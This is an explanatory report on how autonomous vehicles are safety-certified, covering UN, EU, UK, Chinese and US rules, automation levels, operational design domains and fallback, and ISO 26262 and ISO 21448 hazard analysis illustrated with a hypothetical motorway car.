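# Safety Certification of Autonomous Vehicles and Its Requirements for Anomalous Conditions

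## What certification is and the terms it uses

Safety certification of an autonomous vehicle is the process by which a manufacturer or a public authority formally declares that a self-driving vehicle is safe enough to sell or operate. Cars have gone through some form of certification for decades, and the United States issued its first federal safety standard for them in 1967, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Traditional rules cover brakes, lamps, seat belts and other parts that an inspector can measure, and leave the driving to a licensed human. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while switched on. Because an ADS replaces the human driver, someone must also assess the driving itself, including in the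 seconds after a sensor fails or the weather worsens. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for such systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

To explain what certification requires, this section uses the example of a car driving itself on a motorway at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second. The car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software turns their signals into a picture of lanes and other vehicles. Most of that software is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A danger signal modelled on fear would also be a learned component.

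### What someone has to decide

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the UN text requires an ADS to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Certification therefore does not mean that the motorway car will never crash. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, confirms that the text contains no quantitative performance requirements. The maker instead presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

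The certification decision is a judgment about an argument, and reasonable people can differ over it. For example, a careful human driver in heavy rain might slow from 100 km/h to 70 or leave the motorway at the next exit, and people can disagree about which response should be the benchmark. Certification is also for a stated use, so the same car could pass for motorways and fail for city streets.

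### Who decides

Under type approval, a public authority must approve a vehicle design before the maker may sell it. The maker is then responsible for ensuring that every car it builds of that type matches the approved design. The European Union uses type approval, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedure for the ADS of fully automated vehicles. A 1958 treaty provides for countries to recognise one another's approvals under UN regulations, and the United Nations (2026) is now working to adopt a draft regulation on ADS under that treaty.

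The United States relies on self-certification. Under *49 USC 30115*, the maker certifies that the vehicle complies with the applicable safety standards and fixes a permanent label to it. It may not certify a vehicle if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. NHTSA issues no approvals or certificates of its own, though it has tested vehicles for compliance since 1968. Its main power comes after manufacture, when it may order or encourage a recall (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

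A maker can certify only against standards that exist, and in the first half of 2026 Sidley found no federal regulation of ADS comparable to the European one. The motorway car's label would therefore cover its lamps and brakes but not its automated driving, which would still be subject to the law on defects. According to NHTSA's handbook, either the agency or the maker may find a safety-related defect even in equipment that no safety standard covers, and the maker must then notify owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge.

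Type approval can stop a bad design before it reaches the road, but only if the authority's engineers understand the design well enough to see that it is bad. Self-certification lets makers sell vehicles without waiting for official approval, but it depends on the makers' honesty and on the regulator's ability to spot a pattern in incidents that have already happened.

An operating permit concerns the company and the place more than the vehicle's design. In California, for example, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deploying autonomous vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission separately licenses companies to carry passengers in them. A vehicle can have a valid federal label and still not be allowed to operate without a driver in San Francisco. The agency that grants a permit can also suspend it, which stops the service even if no one has found a problem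 with the vehicle's certification.

Aircraft certification involves closer official review than the processes described above. The Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, like the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, and each aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness before it carries passengers. The authority and the applicant agree in advance how the applicant will show compliance, and the authority reviews the work during development. American law does not require official approval before a dealer sells a car.

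### Laws and voluntary standards

The word "standard" has two different meanings in this field. One is a US federal motor vehicle safety standard, which is law. According to NHTSA's handbook, a manufacturer that violates the statutes and rules in this field faces civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation. By statute, a federal safety standard must also be practicable and objective, which is fairly easy to achieve for a brake hose but much harder for good judgment in traffic.

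By "standards", engineers usually mean documents published by private bodies, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of engineers. These standards are voluntary. For example, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) contains "requirements" for choosing criteria for acceptable risk, design, validation and monitoring vehicles in service, but they bind only companies that choose to claim conformity or whose customers insist on it.

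Voluntary standards can acquire legal weight. A legislator can write one into a regulation, an approval authority can accept conformity as part of the evidence for approval, and a court can ask why a maker ignored a standard its competitors followed. However, a maker might satisfy every clause of an ISO standard and still lack the approval it needs to sell the car.

### The driving task and the operational design domain

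Most of the field's vocabulary comes from J3016 (SAE International, 2021). ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* is technically equivalent, and its foreword describes use of the document as "entirely voluntary".

The driving task, or "dynamic driving task", is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. ISO divides it into steering, speed control, watching the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It includes overtaking a lorry on the motorway but not choosing the destination or departure time. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only briefly, after which the driver continues as before.

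The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. One SAE International example is a vehicle that operates only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Sidley reports that the UN draft requires a maker to describe geographic limits, road characteristics, weather and lighting, and the other road users the system will meet. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* standardizes the format of this description. Suppose the maker of the motorway car declares an ODD of motorways with clear lane markings, by day or night, in dry weather or rain, but leaves out snow.

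A narrow ODD makes certification easier in one way, because the maker has fewer conditions to account for. Guidance from the University of York recommends that a developer who cannot show enough safety within the defined conditions consider restricting them further, as may be necessary. The guidance also calls for the developer to show that the vehicle is safe inside its ODD, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The maker of the motorway car that excludes snow therefore still has to prove that the car can recognise snow, though not that it can drive in it.

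### Levels 2, 3 and 4

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). Three are relevant to motorway driving in cars on sale now or soon.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | ADS | ADS |
| Watching the road and responding | Driver, with limited help from the system | ADS | ADS |
| Fallback when the system cannot continue | Driver | Fallback user | ADS |
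| Person in the driver's seat | Supervises at all times | May stop supervising, must respond to a request | Is a passenger |

The main legal distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Under the driver assistance text published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law portal, only an automated driving system (ADS) may release the driver from the driving task, because only an ADS can manage every situation reasonably expected within its operational design domain (ODD). A person using a Level 2 system is still the driver, even if the system steers well for hours.

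Levels describe the roles assigned to the driver and the system, not the system's quality. SAE International calls them "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". The manufacturer assigns the level, and an examiner cannot determine it by watching the car, because the roles depend on the design and the instructions to the user. A Level 2 system remains Level 2 even if the driver falls asleep while it is engaged. Levels also apply to individual features, so the motorway car might offer Level 3 on the motorway and Level 2 on the road home.

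The scheme works poorly outside the profession. Its language was meant for experts, but the media and the public also use it (Kim, 2026). Interpretations differ even within the industry. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes the Level 4 driver as "not allowed to intervene", whereas J3016 lets the designer choose whether a person may take over. J3016 is the better guide on this point because it is the source of the definition. A successor is already in committee draft, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

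### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

When the system cannot continue normally, it needs a fallback, in which either a human takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition (MRC). ISO defines an MRC as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The UN texts of 2026 use "mitigated risk condition" for much the same thing. Despite the word "minimal", the remaining risk can still be high. Depending on the failure, the vehicle may stop on the hard shoulder or in its current lane, and on a motorway stopping in the lane is much more dangerous.

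At Level 3, a fallback user in the vehicle must be ready to take over driving when the ADS issues a request to intervene. The ADS keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. At 100 km/h, a car travels 278 metres in ten seconds. Level 4 requires that the ADS can reach an MRC whenever one is needed, without human help, so a Level 3 car that can park itself only when there is a clear shoulder is still Level 3.

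ISO also treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and the ability to perform one does not imply the ability to perform the other. For certification, a million uneventful kilometres on the motorway are therefore evidence about driving but provide very little evidence about fallback.

### Three kinds of anomaly

An anomalous condition is any state outside normal operation. It can arise in three ways, which engineers treat differently because the car has to detect each one differently.

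Suppose first that a connector shakes loose and the motorway car's front camera goes dead. This is a matter of functional safety, which means protection against malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts and is the subject of the standard ISO 26262. A dead camera is comparatively easy to detect because the images stop arriving. In a similar example from SAE International, a Level 3 ADS loses a radar and can no longer reliably detect objects in its path, so it prompts the fallback user to intervene and slows down while it waits. Whether losing the camera is as serious depends on what the other sensors can still cover. J3016 uses the term "system failure" only for a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

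A camera can work perfectly and still miss a hazard. On a clear evening, with the sun just above the road ahead, images arrive on time and the camera passes its self-test, but glare turns the middle of each image white and hides a lorry. The learned perception system may report an empty lane with high confidence. Because nothing has failed and the design is insufficient for the situation, the case falls under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448. It fits awkwardly into J3016, whose definition of fallback names two triggers, a system failure and an exit from the ODD. Glare on a permitted road in permitted weather is not clearly either. The maker could exclude low sun from the ODD, but customers would then be unable to use the system on westbound evening commutes in fine weather.

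In the final example, it starts to snow. Every part of the car works, and the cameras may detect the snow quite well, but the maker never claimed that the car could drive in it. This is a departure from the ODD, and the response depends on the level of automation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation gives a snowstorm as a reason for a system to call the driver back, while a Level 4 car about to leave its ODD must bring itself to an MRC. The boundary of the ODD is not always sharp. SAE International describes a Level 3 car that needs visible lane lines and crosses a short stretch where they are obscured. The car relies on its map and the vehicle ahead, and it calls for the human only when the lines disappear again for longer. A car might likewise be allowed to keep driving in very light snow, but someone has to specify how much snow is acceptable.

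The classification depends on the maker's declaration as well as on the weather. The same snowfall is a normal operating condition for a car whose ODD includes snow. If the snow covers a lens, the motorway car has a blocked sensor and is also outside its ODD.

Anomalies are the hard part of certification because they are rare and varied, so ordinary driving yields little evidence about them. They also often disable the sensors and software the car needs to detect them. The certifier must therefore accept an argument about situations, most of which never occurred in testing.

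## Which rules apply in which market

The rules a developer has to meet depend on the country of sale, whether the product needs a fallback user, the vehicle category and the date of the application. A small change in one of these can bring the product under a different legal text. For example, the maker of the motorway car can apply for European approval today if the car relies on a fallback user, but the same car without one needs approval under a UN regulation that is not yet in force.

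### The two UN texts and their legal status

Many countries take their vehicle rules from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body. WP.29 administers two treaties that are relevant to automated driving. UN Regulations, made under the 1958 Agreement, bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes Global Technical Regulations (GTRs), made under the 1998 Agreement, as non-binding templates. Each country decides whether and how to put a GTR into its own law. The EU, Japan and South Korea apply UN Regulations, while the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 Agreement.

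On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the same requirements under two agreements. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, and they unanimously approved what is now UN Regulation 185. In a separate vote, 13 countries added the rules to the 1998 Agreement as GTR 26.

In early December 2026, Regulation 185 is still a draft, so no authority can grant an approval under it. The United Nations notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends on 30 January 2027. With 62 parties, 13 objections would stop it, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. Early news reports called the rules adopted, and UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month, but both were wrong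 about Regulation 185.

A country can also accept the regulation but give notice that it will not start applying it on that date. The UN will tell all parties which countries have done so, and a developer should check those notices before counting on a particular market.

GTR 26 had no waiting period. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a favourable WP.29 vote formally establishes a GTR. Each party should then begin bringing some or all of it into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot. A manufacturer cannot apply for approval under GTR 26 itself, only under a national rule based on it.

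WP.29 is also preparing a guidance document that presents the regulatory text alongside explanations and examples. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, WP.29 would consider the guidance in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027. If both timetables hold, Regulation 185 will be in force for some weeks before its guidance is final, and the earliest applicants will have to work from a draft.

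Amendments are already under discussion, with at least two rounds planned and final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. According to its summary of a paper the United Kingdom submitted in September 2026, some of the regulation's requirements have no assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. Until these mismatches are fixed, a manufacturer would do well to agree with its approval authority, before testing starts, on how the authority will check the requirements that lack assessment provisions.

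### What Regulation 185 requires

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It applies to Level 3 and above. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the maker's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

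The performance requirements distinguish nominal, critical and failure situations. The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines the same three categories. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, uncritical encounters in normal driving, such as a lorry merging ahead of the car on a motorway. Critical scenarios include rare events and design weaknesses, and the Commission's examples are heavy rain and a camera dazzled by low sun. Failure scenarios begin with a broken component.

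Of the anomalies described earlier, low sun is therefore a critical scenario and the dead camera is a failure scenario. Snow, which the maker left out of the ODD, is harder to classify. The Commission's newer rules for automated parking cover the edge of the ODD under a separate heading.

For failures, the UN text refers to "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes reading the three words together as any failure in the system's ability to drive within its ODD. This includes warning signals from other vehicle systems, faults inside the ADS, and faults that trigger no warning light but that a driver would perceive. A loose wheel is a plausible example of the last kind, because a human driver would feel the vibration and pull over. An ADS can't detect the vibration unless engineers add a sensor for it, so the manufacturer has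 to work out which faults drivers notice without a warning and find sensors that detect them.

Other requirements concern the company and its safety management system, which is the set of processes the company uses to find and control risks from early design to the end of the vehicle's life. If a test engineer sees in recorded footage that low sun hides lorries from the camera, the system should get that finding to someone with the power to delay the launch and keep a record of the decision. Under the UN rules, an auditor examines these processes, while the approval authority reviews the safety case, which concerns the vehicle.

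Much of the evidence in the safety case will come from simulation, because sudden snowfalls and wrong-way drivers are too rare on real roads for makers to wait for enough of them. The maker must therefore show that its test environments are credible. For example, a simulator that models a low sun but not the glare it causes inside the lens would pass a camera that fails in real low sun. The maker must also combine simulation with controlled tests and real-world data, according to *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's summary (Gardner, 2026).

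The authority can also run confirmatory tests. According to a proposed explanation of that provision on GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor may draw scenarios from the maker's safety claims and may test inside the ODD, at its boundary or beyond it. An assessor could therefore test the motorway car in snow because the maker excluded snow, to see whether the car recognises that it should not be driving there.

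After approval, the manufacturer must monitor how the automated driving system performs on the road and report safety-related incidents and failures. Each vehicle must also have a data storage system that records safety-relevant information for investigators and regulators.

For now, a company that develops an ADS but builds no cars will probably have to seek approval through a carmaker's application. In October 2026 British officials presented initial ideas for approving an ADS as a "separate technical unit", much as authorities already approve some lamps and tyres separately from the car. A supplier could then go through one audit and sell to several carmakers. However, according to the paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the requirements are hard to split between two companies, one company might withhold information from the other, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

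### Regulation 157 and the EU's own rules

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems, has been in force since 2021. According to a copy on the industry website MarkLines, the system may operate only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, in effect motorways. While active, the system drives in place of the driver and must manage all situations, including failures, with a fallback user ready to take over on request.

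The original text limited speed to 60 km/h, which confined the system to traffic jams. A later series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. A developer must therefore check both the regulation number and which series of amendments applies to its vehicle.

Inside Global Tech is wrong to group Regulation 157 with driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control, because in driver assistance the human is still driving. Regulation 157 appears likely to remain in force alongside Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted further changes to Regulation 157 in September 2026, including new provisions on safety management and on using the system in more than one country.

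The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which need no fallback user. The European Commission limited it to three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a predefined route between fixed points, and automated valet parking. It covers, for example, a shuttle on a business park and a driverless lorry running between two depots.

The regulation does not cover a privately owned car that drives itself on any motorway. It does allow "dual mode" vehicles, which have a driver's seat and can also drive themselves, but these may switch modes only at a standstill. The owner of a motorway car would therefore have to stop on the slip road to turn the system on.

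The EU has also limited approval of such vehicles to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting that limit for valet parking, which the European Commission considers ready for mass production. It caps parking speed at 30 km/h and requires the vehicle to avoid colliding with anything in its path.

It also lists physical tests. In one, the car must stop for an object placed on a ramp behind a curve. The object is the size of the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. The authority sets the pass/fail criteria. Tests this specific are feasible for a slow car in a car park, where fairly few things can happen. Writing an equivalent list for a motorway would be much harder.

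The 2026 regulation also widened the definition of valet parking. The EU's legal website still has the original 2022 text with the old definition, so developers should read the consolidated version dated 24 March 2026.

The EU is expected to bring Regulation 185 into its approval law soon after adoption, according to Inside Global Tech. Member states could still limit where an approved vehicle drives, because the European Commission left them the right to regulate the circulation of fully automated vehicles and the safety of local transport services that use them.

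### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom applies UN Regulations under the 1958 Agreement and adds national requirements through the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. After technical approval, a vehicle needs separate authorisation as self-driving. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, and a person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives while the system is on. Companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board need an operator's licence. The Act's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard close to the UN benchmark.

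The Act is a framework. As of July 2026, according to Gardner, the government still had to produce secondary legislation, guidance and procedures for approval, authorisation, licensing and in-use monitoring. He expects the technical requirements to follow the UN text closely. A developer can reasonably prepare one technical file for the EU and the United Kingdom, but cannot yet know everything the British authorisation will require.

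China published a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, the same day as the UN notification. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. Manufacturers therefore have an extra year to make models already approved in China comply.

China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions. For fallback, for example, the standard says a Level 3 system must be able to change lanes while coming to a stop, and the driver must not be able to reactivate the system until the vehicle has been restarted. Because China is not a party to the 1958 Agreement, it does not have to recognise a European approval. A design that satisfies Regulation 185 may therefore need changes before it can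 be sold there.

### The United States

The United States still has no federal standard for automated driving that manufacturers can certify against. GTR 26 did not create one, because a US vote for a GTR only commits the government to consider a rule, and it may decide against one. When NHTSA published the draft of GTR 26 in January 2026, it allowed 30 days for comments and asked whether the requirements were technically feasible, whether they conflicted with existing US standards and how they might affect innovation.

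NHTSA's newer step is to update its ADS guidance, which is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. On 31 July 2026 the agency opened a docket, or public file for comments, on the update. The agency's summary, on GlobalAutoRegs, lists possible chapters on topics including safety cases, safety management, remote assistance, work zones and encounters with emergency responders. NHTSA plans to release drafts chapter by chapter and later combine them. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, and the agency may extend that date. The list overlaps a good deal with the UN text, so a company that prepares for Regulation 185 will already have much of what the guidance is likely to recommend.

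Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not, and another bill of the same name came before the House in 2026. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Developers should follow these bills but plan for current law.

In the United States, binding permission to operate an autonomous vehicle comes from the states, which write traffic law and register vehicles. Their requirements differ, so a national launch means checking each state's rules. California's permit system covers Level 3 cars as well as driverless taxis. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for commercial vehicles operating with no human driver, so it does not cover a private car with a fallback user.

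### Voluntary standards

None of these laws specifies in detail how to do the engineering, so developers turn mainly to five documents. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, ISO 21448 covers SOTIF, ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole ADS, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers the safety case. "TS" stands for technical specification and "PAS" for publicly available specification. ISO can publish either with less agreement among its members than a full international standard needs.

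| Document | What it covers | Does UN, EU or US federal law require conformity? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts | No, but assessors under UN Regulation 157 must be competent in it |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise with nothing broken, because the design is insufficient for the situation | No, but assessors under UN Regulation 157 must be competent in it |
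| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, verification, validation and operation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their data, training and testing | No |
| UL 4600 | What a safety case for an autonomous product should contain and how to evaluate it | No |

Regulation 157 requires assessors to know ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but it does not require the manufacturer to follow either standard. Assessors will probably still look for the analyses those standards describe. A manufacturer may use another method but then has to explain it to an assessor who expected the usual one.

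ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving as a whole, so it seems the natural starting point, though it has limits as a checklist. ISO exempts any system that was in operation or under development before publication in April 2025, which probably includes most systems now close to market. About three-quarters of the document is annexes of examples and background, which impose no requirements. ISO had marked it for revision by December 2025, so a developer who cites it in a safety case should record the edition.

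The standards may become more closely tied to the law. Under a Dutch proposal from October 2026, which has not yet been adopted, UN rules would require makers to run an "AI management system", a set of company processes for handling training data, model changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal aligns those processes with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, among other standards.

### The motorway car's route in the EU and the US

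If the maker wants to sell the motorway car in the EU as a Level 3 vehicle, UN Regulation 157 applies, since the car drives only on motorways and its speed of 100 km/h is below the regulation's 130 km/h limit. The maker applies to the approval authority of one member state and has to show, among other things, what the car does if the front camera fails. It also needs approvals for cybersecurity and software updates, under UN Regulations 155 and 156, and for the whole vehicle. Other member states then accept these approvals. The maker still has to check each country's traffic law, which determines whether the person in the driver's seat may, for example, read a book.

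If the maker wants a Level 4 version, Regulation 157 no longer covers the car because there is no fallback user. Regulation 2022/1426 does not cover it either, because the car has no predefined area or route and has to switch modes while moving. The maker has to wait until at least 30 January 2027 for Regulation 185, and also for the EU to add it to its approval law. In the meantime, the maker can build the safety management system and write the safety case, which take longest to prepare. It will also need member states whose traffic law allows a car to travel at motorway speed with no driver.

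In the United States, if a Level 3 or Level 4 car has a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, its maker can certify it against the existing federal standards without any federal review of the automated driving. The maker should still write a safety case, because if NHTSA investigates why the car failed to detect a lorry against a low sun, the maker will need to show what it knew and did about glare.

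In the United States, a maker also considers the rules of the states where it expects customers. Mercedes-Benz has obtained permission for a Level 3 motorway system in both Germany and California. The German authority approved it under Regulation 157 in December 2021, when the regulation's speed limit was still 60 km/h. California issued a permit in June 2023 for use on certain highways in daylight at up to 40 mph.

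## Working out what can go wrong and how badly

Before designing safeguards, the maker of the motorway car has to analyse malfunctions, such as the dead camera, under ISO 26262 and cases such as the low sun under ISO 21448. It needs both analyses because, as ISO (2022) explains, ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses only faults that make the car deviate from it.

The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, has published worked examples of both for NHTSA. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) applies ISO 26262 to a system that keeps a car in its lane. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applies the ISO 21448 approach to a Level 3 motorway system much like the motorway car's. Both analyse generic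 designs, so their results illustrate the methods and are not findings about any product on sale.

### Rating a malfunction

Analysts list the system's functions and ask how each could go wrong. Brewer and colleagues used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which applies a fixed set of guidewords to every function. For the motorway car's forward perception, "loss of function" means the car gets no information about the road ahead, and "not requested" could mean it brakes for an obstacle that does not exist. "Locked function" could mean the camera keeps sending its last good picture, which is harder to notice than if it sent nothing.

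The harm a failure causes depends on where the car is when it happens. Losing forward perception might damage a bumper in an empty car park, but it can kill people in motorway traffic. Analysts therefore combine each hazard with driving situations to form "hazardous events" and rate each event separately. Brewer and colleagues considered 48 situations for lane centring and 201 for conventional brakes.

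Each event gets three ratings:

| Class | Severity of injury | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
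| 4 | – | High probability | – |

ISO 26262 has a lookup table that converts the ratings into an ASIL. When every rating is class 1 or above, the table gives the same result as adding the class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, the company's normal quality management is enough. The hazard takes the highest ASIL of any of its events.

Suppose the motorway car loses all forward perception at 100 km/h while following a van. If the van brakes hard, the car will hit it at a speed that could kill, so severity is 3. The car spends much of its operating time following other traffic on motorways, so exposure is 4. Nobody is driving, so controllability is 3. The total is 10, which corresponds to ASIL D.

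Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the camera breaks, so fitting a more reliable camera would not lower the rating. The standard covers breakdown rates separately, through hardware failure metrics.

### Why controllability gets the worst rating

Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. These people can include those outside the car, but the van driver can do little about a car approaching from behind.

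Brewer and colleagues rated the unexpected loss of lane centring ASIL B or ASIL D, depending only on what they assumed about the driver. They rated it ASIL B when an attentive driver was supervising the system, and ASIL D for a Level 2 car whose driver had stopped paying attention and for every car at Level 3 or above.

They based that assumption partly on simulator studies. After less than an hour of automated driving, people took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than when driving manually. Other research suggested that drivers needed around ten seconds to refocus on the road. A driver who looks up may not know which functions have stopped working, and has to decipher the dashboard while steering through traffic.

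Level 4 and 5 vehicles may have no steering wheel for an occupant to use if something fails. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability for such vehicles, so they chose the most cautious class. They accepted that another, sufficiently independent system in the car could make a failure more controllable, but they did not assume the car would have one. Similarly, if a manufacturer wanted a better rating because a camera keeps the driver attentive, the monitoring system would need its own functional safety assessment.

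### Safety goals and the time available

Each hazard leads to at least one safety goal, a top-level requirement that inherits the hazard's ASIL. A safety goal describes what the car must achieve without specifying the technology. For the motorway car, one goal might be "Prevent a collision caused by loss of forward perception (ASIL D)." "Fit a second camera" would be a poor safety goal because it specifies a solution before anyone has compared the alternatives.

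The goal also needs a time limit. The fault-tolerant time interval is the time from a fault to the earliest possible harm if no safeguard acts. Suppose the van is two seconds ahead, also at 100 km/h, and brakes at 6 m/s² just as the car loses its forward perception. If the car holds its speed, it hits the van after about 4.3 seconds, at a closing speed of about 93 km/h.

If the car can brake only as hard as the van, the safeguard has to detect the fault and start braking within the first two of those 4.3 seconds to avoid a collision. A human who needs ten seconds to refocus can't do that, so the car needs a way to slow down safely without forward perception, or a second source of perception that still works after the fault.

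These figures depend on the assumed gap and braking rate, and a shorter gap would leave less time. The maker has to choose and defend the values, because a standard may not supply them. For a steer-by-wire system, Brewer and colleagues wrote a safety goal requiring the correct steering within a set number of seconds, but left the number blank because they found no standard that specified it.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

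Developing a whole perception system to ASIL D is expensive and, for learned components, may not be feasible. ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which the maker divides a requirement between independent elements that can each meet the safety goal alone. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one ASIL C and one ASIL A. It can also become one ASIL D requirement and one that needs only quality management, so a simple ASIL D safeguard can be paired with a complex element that has no ASIL.

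The motorway car could have a camera channel and a radar channel, each developed to ASIL B and each able to make the car brake for the van. The software that chooses between them would still need to meet ASIL D, since a fault there could defeat both. The hardware failure targets continue to apply to the safety goal as a whole.

The maker has to prove that the channels are independent. If both draw power through the same fuse, or run on the same processor, one fault can disable both and the split is invalid. Part 9 of the standard, which contains the rules for decomposition, therefore also covers how to analyze such dependent failures.

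Each channel must also be good enough to do the job. Brewer and colleagues considered steering a car by braking the wheels on one side if its power steering failed. The brakes are a separate system, but the team doubted that braking could provide more than minimal steering. Such a backup might keep a car in its lane on a straight road but not on a bend.

### The low-sun case under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 begins with a "functional insufficiency", a weakness in the system's specification or technical capability. A "triggering condition" is something in the driving scenario that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway. The weakness is poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

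In the low-sun case, the weakness is the camera's limited ability to capture very bright and very dark areas in one image. The triggering condition is the sun just above the road, which hides the lorry. There may also be a weakness in the specification, if nobody wrote down what the software should report when part of the road isn't visible. Becker and colleagues use a similar example, in which glare exceeds the limits of a Level 3 car's front camera on a permitted road in good weather.

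The risk assessment is simpler than under ISO 26262. Analysts ask whether the event could injure someone and whether the people involved might be unable to avoid it easily. If both answers are yes, as they clearly are for the lorry, analysts examine the event further without assigning an ASIL.

The maker then has to change something, for example by excluding low sun from the ODD, adding a sensor that glare does not affect, or making the software recognise a washed-out image and slow the car. Radar is an obvious addition, but it has its own triggering conditions. Becker and colleagues list six, including a film of water on the antenna, which can weaken or block the signal. On an evening when the sun comes out after heavy rain, the camera could face glare while the radar is still wet. Both sensors could then perform badly, even if their channels share no wiring or software and satisfy every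 independence requirement for faults. The maker therefore needs to look for triggering conditions, as well as faults, that affect both sensors.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For example, low sun becomes a known hazardous scenario once an engineer records it. After the developer fixes the problem and shows that the fix works, low sun becomes a known scenario that is not hazardous. The developer can ignore unknown scenarios that the car would handle safely.

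The hard part is finding hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. Manufacturers look for them through road tests, simulation and structured brainstorming, and can use the results of one method in another. For example, if a test car encounters an odd combination of glare and wet road, engineers can reproduce it in simulation and add a vehicle cutting in.

How much searching is enough remains an open question. Industry experts told Becker and colleagues that nobody is likely to find every unknown hazard, and that the standard gave little help in deciding how long to test. The 2019 version left the developer to choose and justify a test length. A design change can also introduce new hazards, so a maker that fixes a problem after a million kilometres may have to start counting again.

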